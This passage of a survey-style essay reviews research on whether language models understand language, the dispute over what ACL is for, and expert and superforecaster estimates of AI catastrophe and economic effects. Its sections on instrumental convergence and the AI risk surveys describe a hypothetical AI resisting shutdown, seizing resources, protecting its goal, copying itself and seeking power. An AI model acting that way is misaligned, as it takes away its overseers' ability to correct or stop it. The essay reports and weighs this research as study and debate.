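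Several participants think thought experiments cannot settle the dispute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this view to the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, who argues that researchers should examine whether a model's internal representations have the structure that contact with the world is supposed to provide. Piantadosi and Hill likewise hold that a model's training data and design do not reveal what it means by a word.

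*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews findings from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained network. Its main example is a pattern of activity in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern appeared when the input described the bridge in different words or languages, or showed a picture of it, and it reached its highest levels only for that bridge. When researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude said it was the bridge. The pattern therefore affected what the model wrote.

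Beckmann and Queloz consider this a basic kind of understanding, the grasp that many descriptions belong to one thing. They also describe two more demanding kinds, which are knowing how such things are in fact connected and finding a principle that unifies many facts. They accept that shallow statistical tricks operate alongside these mechanisms in the same model. If they are right, a verdict on the model as a whole is much less useful, and researchers have to ask which mechanism produced a given answer. The bridge result does not refute Bender and Koller, because a model that accepts pictures has learned from more than text.

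Sceptics can point to tests that models passed for the wrong reasons. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe a task in which a system reads an argument and chooses which of two statements fits it. Google's BERT model came close to human accuracy. Other researchers then found that words such as "not" were clues to the right answer, and when they removed these clues, BERT did no better than guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer warn that larger models can exploit correlations too subtle for people to notice, so a test of human understanding may not measure understanding in a machine.

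*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same problem in models newer than BERT, which often answered key questions about a concept correctly without having grasped it. The paper calls this failure pervasive. The finding is compatible with the bridge result, because a model could have an internal pattern for a concept and still fail to use it where it is needed.

### One joke and six conclusions

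Suppose that someone makes up a joke today: "The lighthouse keeper's wife left him because he only noticed her once every twelve seconds." A language model trained on older text explains that a lighthouse beam sweeps round and lights each spot briefly, and that the joke gives the keeper the habits of his lamp. The explanation is correct. None of the researchers discusses this joke, but their accounts imply the following conclusions:

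| Account | What the correct explanation shows | What could change the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | The reader supplies the meaning, and a text-only model has learned a reflection of it | Training that connects words with objects or speakers' intents |
| Piantadosi and Hill | The model probably has part of the meaning of "lighthouse" and "notice" | Internal states that do not relate these concepts in the right way |
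| Mandelkern and Linzen | Very little, since "lighthouse" could refer to lighthouses even in a wrong explanation | A good argument that models stand outside the community of speakers |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | The explanation has no literal meaning, though a reader can learn from it | Evidence that the model has implicit intentions to communicate |
| Mahowald and colleagues | The fluent wording shows formal competence, and the content is one piece of evidence for functional competence | Failure on other jokes that need the same knowledge |
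| Mitchell and Krakauer | Nothing definite until somebody has ruled out a shortcut | Success on tests that remove the likely shortcuts |

Some of these conclusions conflict only over the words "understand" and "meaning", and no experiment will settle that part of the dispute. Without those words, Bender and Koller could agree with Piantadosi and Hill that the model relates lighthouses to lamps and attention much as people do, and that a model trained on text alone has never connected the word "lighthouse" with a building. Mandelkern and Linzen could accept both claims, because the history of a word is separate from what a model has learned about lighthouses.

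Other disagreements would remain after the change of vocabulary, such as whether a model relied on a shortcut. It might have learned that people who ask for an explanation of a joke expect to read that one thing behaves like another. To test this, researchers could write 200 new jokes and make a small change that spoils each one. If the keeper noticed his wife "for twelve hours a day", for example, the link with the beam would be gone. A model that still explained the beam would be relying on the usual form of such answers. Researchers could also look for an internal pattern that represents the sweeping beam, suppress it, and see whether the model can still explain the joke. People who disagree about the word "understand" could agree in advance on how to score both experiments.

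Whether the model intends to communicate is harder to classify. Facts about its internal states are relevant, but researchers would first have to agree on what counts as an implicit intention, and they could disagree about that the same way they disagree about understanding.

The choice of definition can still matter in practice. Mitchell and Krakauer point out that people want to know how far they can trust machines to drive cars or diagnose diseases. A hospital needs to know whether a model will still perform well in unusual cases, but it can ignore whether the model's words refer to anything. Someone who wonders whether a chatbot's apology is sincere has more reason to care about intentions. Mitchell and Krakauer also suggest that large-scale prediction from correlations might be a new, nonhuman kind of understanding with different strengths.

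Researchers' training only partly explains how they define understanding. It helps explain why neuroscientists thought of aphasia and philosophers of Kripke, but it explains their conclusions much less well. Bender and Linzen disagree although both are linguists, and philosophers on both sides of the argument about reference rely on the same classic texts.

### The argument over what ACL is for

Bender (2024) used her presidential address to the ACL that August, *ACL Is Not an AI Conference*, to contrast her own field with AI. Researchers in her field ask how languages differ, how well a technique works for a given purpose and whom a technology might harm. AI researchers, as she describes them, ask how to build thinking machines that surpass people. She blames the pursuit of such machines for unmanageably large datasets and for demands that researchers compare their work with commercial models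 whose training data they cannot inspect. She also complains that reviewers dismiss papers that use no large language model or that study one language in careful detail.

Yoav Goldberg, an NLP researcher, replied the same day in *ACL is not an AI Conference (?)* (Goldberg, 2024). He agrees with her title but accuses her of attacking a straw man, since her description of AI fits certain billionaires and prophets of doom better than the academic field. He defends comparison with closed commercial models wherever it bears on a paper's claims. He also argues that ACL is not a computational linguistics conference either, because people who use computers to answer questions about language publish elsewhere, and he closes with the line "Activism leads to bad science."

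In ChangeLing Lab's *Is ACL an AI (or NLP or CL) Conference?*, the computational linguist David Mortensen objects to both boundaries. He calls AI a marketing term and thinks that linguistics, NLP and machine learning all belong at ACL. His own experience supports part of Bender's complaint. A reviewer once gave one of his linguistics papers a very low score because its machine-learning methods were not new, although the paper used them to answer a question about particular languages. Another reviewer attacked the same paper for ignoring linguistic theory. In his experience, editors with a broader view often correct such reviews.

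Mortensen traces the hostility to a split within linguistics. The generative school, which dominated in North America from the 1950s, described language with discrete symbols and strict rules. Other linguists have long described language through statistical patterns in use, and for them machine learning is a natural tool. Bender trained in a grammatical theory that grew out of the generative school. If Mortensen is right, "linguist" is too broad a category to predict someone's view of language models, and their tradition within linguistics would be a better predictor.

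All three are doing boundary work, and each would give a different group the authority to judge research on language models. Evidence bears on part of their disagreement. Goldberg argues that reasoning belongs to NLP because people reason in language, though he allows that not all reasoning is linguistic. Mahowald and colleagues describe people with aphasia who show that much reasoning is not linguistic. This evidence limits Goldberg's claim about human minds, but it can't determine which papers a conference should accept.

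The issue returned in July 2026, when Philip Resnik told the ACL's annual meeting that the field was suffering a "success catastrophe". According to the summary in Language Log's *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote*, he accepts that language models are now part of the field's work, but complains that studying language as a human ability has given way to using it to get information in and out of AI systems. He also says the resources language models require have destroyed the variety of approaches that used to correct the field's mistakes.

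### What large models did to the field

In interviews with Quanta Magazine, 19 current and former NLP researchers explained why the stakes felt so high. Christopher Callison-Burch, a computer scientist, got early access to GPT-3 in 2020 and tried it on his students' dissertation topics. He thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month, and he describes the experience as a career crisis. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, many of the problems that researchers had been working on disappeared in a day, according to Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI. Some doctoral students formed support groups.

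The new models also came largely from outside academic NLP. Sam Bowman, then a professor and now at Anthropic, recalls that the companies scaling up models had little contact with the field, and that researchers for a while frowned on papers about GPT-3 because it was a private product. Anna Rogers, a computer scientist, gave up an idea for a new test because she thought it would amount to testing OpenAI's product for free. Others argued that a field had to study the most capable systems available. These researchers disagreed about what counts as research, and their positions could easily affect which evidence about understanding they were willing to consider.

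Younger researchers felt pressure to choose a side. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student, said that anyone who wanted to do lasting work had to choose one, because the choice determined how they looked at problems. Julie Kallini, then an undergraduate, saw people she admired on opposite sides and did not know which to join. In these accounts, opinions seem to spread through supervisors and research programmes, by both training and selection. The interviews are evidence that this happened, but they are edited recollections from a small group and cannot establish how common it was.

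### Motives and arguments

Jurisdiction, meaning who counts as the expert on language, explains parts of the dispute that definitions do not. If language models understand language, their builders have a claim to be the experts on it; otherwise linguists keep that claim. This explains why a disagreement about one word led to what Pavlick calls "understanding wars", and why people argued about reviewing and the name of a conference as well as the nature of meaning. It may also explain why the sides looked more sharply divided in public than the 2022 survey found them to be.

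Professional threat is a poor explanation of where the octopus argument came from. Bender and Koller had tested GPT-2 for the paper by December 2019, six months before OpenAI released GPT-3 and almost three years before ChatGPT. BERT had already changed the field's priorities, so they may have felt some threat, but most of the upheaval that the interviewees describe came later.

Even a correct account of someone's motives does not settle whether their argument is sound. Bender's field might lose standing if text carried enough information to connect words with things, but that has no bearing on whether it does. The same applies to her opponents. Hill worked at DeepMind and Linzen has a position at Google, whose products look better if language models' words have meaning. A reader who dismissed both sides for their interests would have no arguments left to assess, even though anyone can check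 the premises.

Experts' interests matter more when outsiders have to take their word. Linzen told Quanta that it can be confusing to treat an exchange as scientific when some participants have a stake in a company that could be worth $50 billion. A developer's account of an unpublished test on an unreleased model deserves suspicion because nobody else can repeat the test. But Christopher Potts, who chairs Stanford's linguistics department, could test GPT-3 himself. He gave it logic questions, expecting to show his colleagues that it had only memorised its answers. After several attempts, he told them that it was much more than a party trick.

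## Forecasts of AI catastrophe by safety researchers, other AI researchers and superforecasters

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction by putting questions to a model, as Christopher Potts could with his doubts about GPT-3. Experts who estimate the risk have to rely on theoretical arguments, historical comparisons and trends in AI progress, and they reach very different answers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) contrasts two computer scientists, Yann LeCun, who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe (informally, "P(doom)") below 1%, and Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%.

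### Safety researchers and other AI researchers

To find out what lies behind such differences, Field emailed 1,090 people who worked in AI or had studied machine learning at graduate level. Most were authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% replied, giving 111 respondents. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the average ratings for six of these were:

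| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn our AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
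| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here meant AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Safety researchers were much more likely than the others to think that existing methods could produce it, so the groups disagreed about capability as well as risk. They differed surprisingly little about whether advanced systems would try to preserve themselves, but much more about whether people could turn such a system off.

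On the first statement, the safety researchers' average was 1.70 points below the academics', about 1.4 times the standard deviation of all the answers. But safety researchers made up only 9.3% of respondents, or about ten people, and most came from a single AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. Probably only seven of them rated the statements, since all nine of the group's averages are multiples of one seventh. If one of them had answered 5 instead of 1, the group's average would have risen from 1.57 to 2.14. People who apply for a safety fellowship presumably take the risks seriously already, so the gap is poor evidence that working on safety makes researchers more worried.

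Differences between the three groups account for roughly a fifth of the variation in answers to the first statement, judging by the published averages, and nearly all of that is due to the safety researchers. Differences between academics and industry staff alone account for about 1%. If company employees play down the risk to protect their employers, the effect was too small to show up here.

### Instrumental convergence

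Field also asked how well respondents knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals. Suppose an AI system runs a railway and its goal is to make the trains arrive on time. It cannot do that if somebody switches it off, it could do it better with more computing power, and it would stop trying if somebody gave it a different goal. A system that was good enough at planning might therefore resist shutdown, acquire resources and protect its goal, although nobody had programmed it to. The same reasoning would apply if the goal were to cure malaria. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of this argument in 2008.

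These intermediate goals would be useful to a system that plans far ahead in pursuit of a fixed goal, but developers may not build such a system, or they might be able to train it to accept being switched off. A researcher can therefore understand the argument and still think the risk is low.

In Field's survey, 63% of respondents and 70% of academics had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Only 21% of all respondents knew it well or fairly well, which the paper's abstract mistakenly gives as the share who had heard of it. Respondents were also unfamiliar with some terms from their own field. For example, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the principle of choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data. Yet 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives would emerge in advanced AI, which is roughly the idea behind instrumental convergence.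 Many must have accepted this idea without being familiar with the term, so a vocabulary test probably underestimates how many had met it.

Respondents who knew the term better were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Field found a larger difference with "scalable oversight", or methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Of the respondents who knew this term, 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the seven safety researchers probably all knew the term, and their average rating of 1.29 is too low for any of them to have agreed. If so, excluding them would raise the 15% to a little over 20%, which is still well below 41%.

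### Tools, agents and a reading experiment

Field describes two clusters of beliefs. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that humans could turn off a misbehaving system. They also usually wanted AGI sooner. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who believed AIs would develop their own drives also tended to believe that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

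Field calls these distinct worldviews, but the analysis grouped statements rather than people, so it doesn't establish that researchers fall into two camps. 43% agreed that catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both. For example, someone could reasonably think that the chance of catastrophe is 2%, that some colleagues exaggerate it, and that 2% is still alarming.

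Each respondent then read one of four short texts, which the survey software chose at random. Three were warnings:

- an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on why an AI system might pursue the wrong goal
- an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that mostly concerns other technologies
- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee

The fourth text, used as a comparison, was a *WIRED* news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. After reading, respondents rated the nine statements again. Their concern rose slightly, but Field could not distinguish the change from chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Only 87 people, about 22 per text, continued past the reading, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Reading for less than five minutes is also a weak substitute for studying a subject.

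The written comments show that some respondents understood the text but rejected it. One complained that it extrapolated a trend, and pointed out that the same reasoning applied to computer chips would predict transistors smaller than physics allows. Another thought it was dramatic and contained no evidence.

### The AI Impacts surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports on a much larger survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in October 2023. The researchers wrote to every author they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. They offered each person $50 to take part and said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. About 15%, or 2,778 people, responded.

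Respondents imagined that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and estimated the chance that its long-run effect would be extremely bad, "e.g. human extinction". The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 9%. Nearly all respondents also answered one of three questions about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer to each was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

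These figures varied little between kinds of AI researcher. Academics and industry staff both gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave 10%, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe. Seniority made little difference, since 58% of all respondents and 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations thought an extremely bad outcome at least 5% likely. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, but the published comparisons of risk estimates do not include area, so it is unknown whether, for example, robotics researchers are more worried than computer vision researchers.

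Members of the same group disagreed with each other much more than these group medians differed. Of all respondents, 42% put the chance of the extremely bad outcome below 5%, while 38% put it at 10% or more. Respondents were also probably more doubtful than Field's safety researchers about one prediction of instrumental convergence, that AI systems will seek power. Of eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, "take actions to attain power" was the only one to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance.

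Some participants objected to the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven said he regretted taking part because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The objection has some merit, since two people who both answer 5% may be imagining quite different events. Small probabilities are also hard to report reliably. Grace and colleagues mention a study in which laypeople's estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question gave the odds of other rare events as examples. AI researchers' mathematical training may make them less easily swayed by wording, but an answer of 5% from someone who rarely estimates such odds should not be taken literally.

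A bias towards worried respondents is less likely to explain the median. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. It also mentions a 2024 survey, whose results AI Impacts had not published as of October 2025. The 2023 answers are now three years old, and AI has advanced so much since then that researchers may well answer differently today.

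### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

AI researchers know the technology but do not usually practise forecasting. Superforecasters have made accurate forecasts in past tournaments, though they usually have no special training in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes an attempt to combine the two kinds of expertise. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, so participants had a reason to try to change each other's minds.

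Grace and colleagues give each group's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause humanity to go extinct by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

After months of argument, the AI experts' median estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Knowledge of AI cannot fully explain the gap, because experts on nuclear and biological risks gave an estimate close to that of the AI experts. Both groups of experts have spent their careers working on a serious danger. That work could teach people to notice how disasters happen and also attract people who already expect them.

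Individuals differed far more than groups did. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of experts and superforecasters gave estimates from less than one in a million to 37%. Some of the gap between the groups may come from differences in practice with small probabilities. Superforecasters are used to distinguishing 0.3% from 3%, while someone without that practice may use a few per cent to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

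### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
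|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The more worried group therefore made better forecasts of AI progress. But unexpectedly fast progress in language models would have affected all four outcomes, so they do not count as four separate pieces of evidence.

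The experts' expectation of rapid change made their forecasts about climate technology less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own domain were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

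The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. A good record up to 2025 therefore gives no clear reason to trust either the 3% or the 0.38%. More of the questions can be scored in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

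Forecasters worried about AI had a better record on AI research in a later exercise. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the typical participant, in an admitted oversimplification, as a junior AI professional who expects AI to surpass people at all tasks by 2040 and fears terrible consequences. The median forecast for 2025 was close to the outcome on most of five tests of AI research skills. People with views common in AI safety can evidently forecast AI capabilities accurately a year ahead, which the superforecasters of 2022 had not managed over three years. But forecasting a catastrophe involves more than forecasting what a model will be able to do.

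### Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk

The tournament left it unclear why the two sides had failed to persuade each other. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project to find out, and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify what divides them. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The worried participants were all domain experts, recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement.

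An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse of civilisation in which, from some point before 2100, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million for at least a million years. At the start, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe due to AI by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. Eight weeks later, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The debate explained little of even this change, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

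The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% does not measure how much AI experts and superforecasters differ in general. The project is useful for showing how the participants handled their disagreement.

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100. For each possible crux, participants estimated how likely the event was, and how high they would put the risk if it happened and if it didn't. The average of these two risk estimates, weighted by the likelihood of each outcome, must equal the participant's current estimate, by the same rule of probability that connects capability and harm.

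In one of the institute's illustrations, a worried participant starts with an estimate of 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of a reassuring event. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%; if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 25%. The reassuring event would change this person's mind a great deal, but the more likely result would move them slightly further from the sceptics.

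One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair of participants from opposite sides from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Progress in many AI abilities and the near-term economic effects of AI were weak cruxes. The two sides often needed different evidence to change their minds. The worried group mostly wanted to know how research on controlling AI would go, while the sceptics wanted to see whether AI would help to produce lethal technologies or would seek power in harmful ways.

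The institute examined four possible explanations for the remaining gap. The first, that participants had not tried hard enough or had not understood each other, seems unlikely because sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, worried participants spent 31, and both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well. Different expectations for the years before 2030 also explained little of the gap.

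Different long-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would very likely surpass people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. If neither group expects AI to cause a catastrophe without reaching that level, the risk once it does is about 0.13% by the sceptics' estimates and 23% by the worried group's. Their disagreement about 2100 is therefore almost entirely about what such a system would do and how people would respond, rather than whether it will exist.

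The sceptics also expected slower change. They thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the worried group said 2045. The groups' estimates for the next thousand years were close. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad, compared with 40% for the worried group. A policymaker who reads only the figures for 2100 could miss this similarity. Some sceptics considered their own estimates alarmingly high, and one called a 1% risk high.

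The last explanation was that the groups' worldviews differ on more than AI. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while worried participants started from the fact that the arrival of humans drove many large mammals to extinction. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, such as the one for instrumental convergence, while the sceptics usually wanted a demonstration. This resembles the differences Knorr Cetina found between the epistemic cultures of physics and biology. Forecasting tournaments could also plausibly teach people to distrust long chains of reasoning. But the institute does not know whether the difference comes from professional training, personality or something else.

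Participants also expected their peers to influence them. For both groups, one of the most informative things to learn about the future was whether people they respected would change their minds. The institute thinks this is mainly because a trusted colleague's change of mind would suggest new evidence had appeared. If so, members of a close community could come to share an opinion without each checking the reasons for it.

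### Which premises divide the two sides

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to look for the sources of disagreement about AI among guests on 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and 2026. The models summarised each guest's views, then broke the summaries down into conclusions and the premises behind them, including some that the guest left unstated. Next they compared each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker and listed the premises that conflicted. Finally, they separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if another were resolved. At each stage two models worked independently, and a third made the final decision.

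Some types of premise are more common than others, so they would produce more disagreements even if all types were equally controversial. Koçak and colleagues therefore compared the observed share of each type with its share of all premises:

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
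| Present or past fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy are typical of experts who disagree about the risk of AI catastrophe. Both think human extinction would be unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks many good AI systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks humanity would get no second chance after a failure.

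People have checked only part of the method. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the chains of reasoning that the models had extracted, found nothing invented, and had no reservations about 196. However, they worked from summaries that the models had written, so they would not have caught mistakes in the summaries. Deciding whether two premises really conflict is harder than extracting them. For that stage, Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed with each other, which is weaker evidence because models can share the same mistakes.

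Speakers might also agree about values less than the table suggests, because the models labelled 42.5% of value premises as unstated and inferred them. Still, the method does detect prominent disputes about values. In arguments about whether AI companions are good for people, values accounted for about a third of disagreements.

*Roots of Disagreement* used very different methods and also found that the sides differ mainly about how events would unfold. This agreement makes the finding more credible than either study would alone. Neither study shows that the sides correspond to disciplines. Koçak and colleagues sorted speakers by their conclusions, and the podcast's host had chosen the guests, so their results describe prominent people who accept invitations to long interviews.

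### Ignorance of safety arguments and selection

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. By contrast, 55% of the AI researchers asked in the 2023 AI Impacts survey said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

A selection effect could also produce the link that Field found, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Grace and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. These medians are safer to rely on than a more striking comparison in the paper's appendix, where 71%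 of the first group and 34% of the second gave an extremely bad outcome a chance above 10%. Another table in the appendix gives both groups a median of 5% on that question, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%.

AI Impacts also reports that the median estimate among respondents who had barely thought about the subject was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. If not knowing the arguments usually led AI researchers to dismiss the risk, these respondents should have given lower estimates.

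The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when people learn more. If ignorance keeps concern low, learning the arguments should raise it. If worried people choose to study the arguments, learning them should change little. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, questioned an audience at Harvard before and after an hour-long event in March 2026. Nate Soares, who wrote a book with Eliezer Yudkowsky arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, gave a short talk. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. Of the people who attended, 89 answered both times:

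| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers became more worried, as the ignorance explanation predicts. Before the event, however, people who knew the arguments well were no more worried than those who knew them slightly. Their median estimate was already about 50%, far above what AI researchers gave in 2023, so nearly everyone in the room had probably come because the subject concerned them. The question also asked them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised their answers. No comparison group heard a sceptical talk, and the speaker was one of the study's two authors. Newcomers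 who changed their views within an hour might change them back after hearing the other side.

The sceptics in *Roots of Disagreement* are a better test of whether knowledge produces concern. They spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could explain the worried side's arguments, but raised their median estimate by only 0.02 percentage points. Ignorance is not a plausible explanation of low concern among people like them. However, the institute had recruited them for their scepticism, and most were not AI researchers. A machine-learning engineer who has never considered the arguments might react more like the newcomers at Harvard.

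The evidence therefore limits the ignorance explanation more than it supports the selection explanation. None of these studies asked safety researchers what they believed before they entered the field. A safety fellowship with more suitable applicants than places could collect that evidence fairly easily. It could choose among them by lottery and ask all of them for their estimates before the programme and a year later. High initial estimates among the applicants would point to selection, and a larger rise among those who won a place would show the effect of training.

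## Economists and AI specialists on the economic effects of AI

Economic forecasts are easier to check than forecasts of extinction, because governments publish figures for growth and employment several times a year. According to a popular account, economists doubt AI will change these figures much, while people who work on AI expect an upheaval. If a person's field determined their opinion in any simple way, economic forecasts should show it clearly.

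### A dispute within economics

The widest disagreement about growth is among economists. They disagree about total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment, which has recently grown by about 1% a year in the United States. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) sorts the research into three schools. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, represents the most sceptical school. He estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term.

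In Acemoglu's method, the productivity gain from AI is roughly the average saving on the tasks it makes cheaper, multiplied by those tasks' share of all costs. For example, a 14% saving on tasks that make up 5% of costs would raise productivity by 0.7%, or 0.07 percentage points a year over ten years. Acemoglu's estimate is small because he thinks most tasks AI can currently affect are worth little, or that AI cannot yet do them reliably, or both. The method leaves out any effect AI might have on the speed of scientific research.

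Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who are also economists, reviewed models in which AI automates research as well as production. In most growth models, each additional machine adds less than the last because the number of workers can't keep up. If machines could replace workers, that limit would disappear:

Y = A × K

growth rate of K = s × A

In the growth model Y = AK, Y is output, K is the stock of machines and A is the output per machine. A share s of output goes into building more machines, and wear is ignored. If A is 0.3 and s is 20%, the stock and the economy grow by 6% a year. If AI also does the research that raises A, the stock grows faster, reaching 12% a year when A has doubled. If A keeps rising by a steady percentage each year, the economy's growth rate rises exponentially. If a larger stock of machines also makes A rise faster, output in the model becomes infinite at a finite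 date, so something outside the model would have to stop the process.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for "explosive growth", meaning growth far above recent rates. They put its probability by 2100 at about 50% if somebody develops AI that can broadly replace human labour, though they think regulation, physical limits or problems in controlling AI could prevent it. A group of economists with intermediate views expects AI to add between 0.25 and 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Some of them think that industries AI barely affects will slow average productivity growth.

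These views conflict less than they seem to from the numbers, because Acemoglu's estimate is based on AI not much better than today's, while the models of explosive growth are based on AI that can do nearly everything. The economist Tom Cunningham concluded in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and largely agree about the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by asking people to forecast the economy if AI reached a specified level of capability.

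### Forecasts by economists, AI specialists and superforecasters

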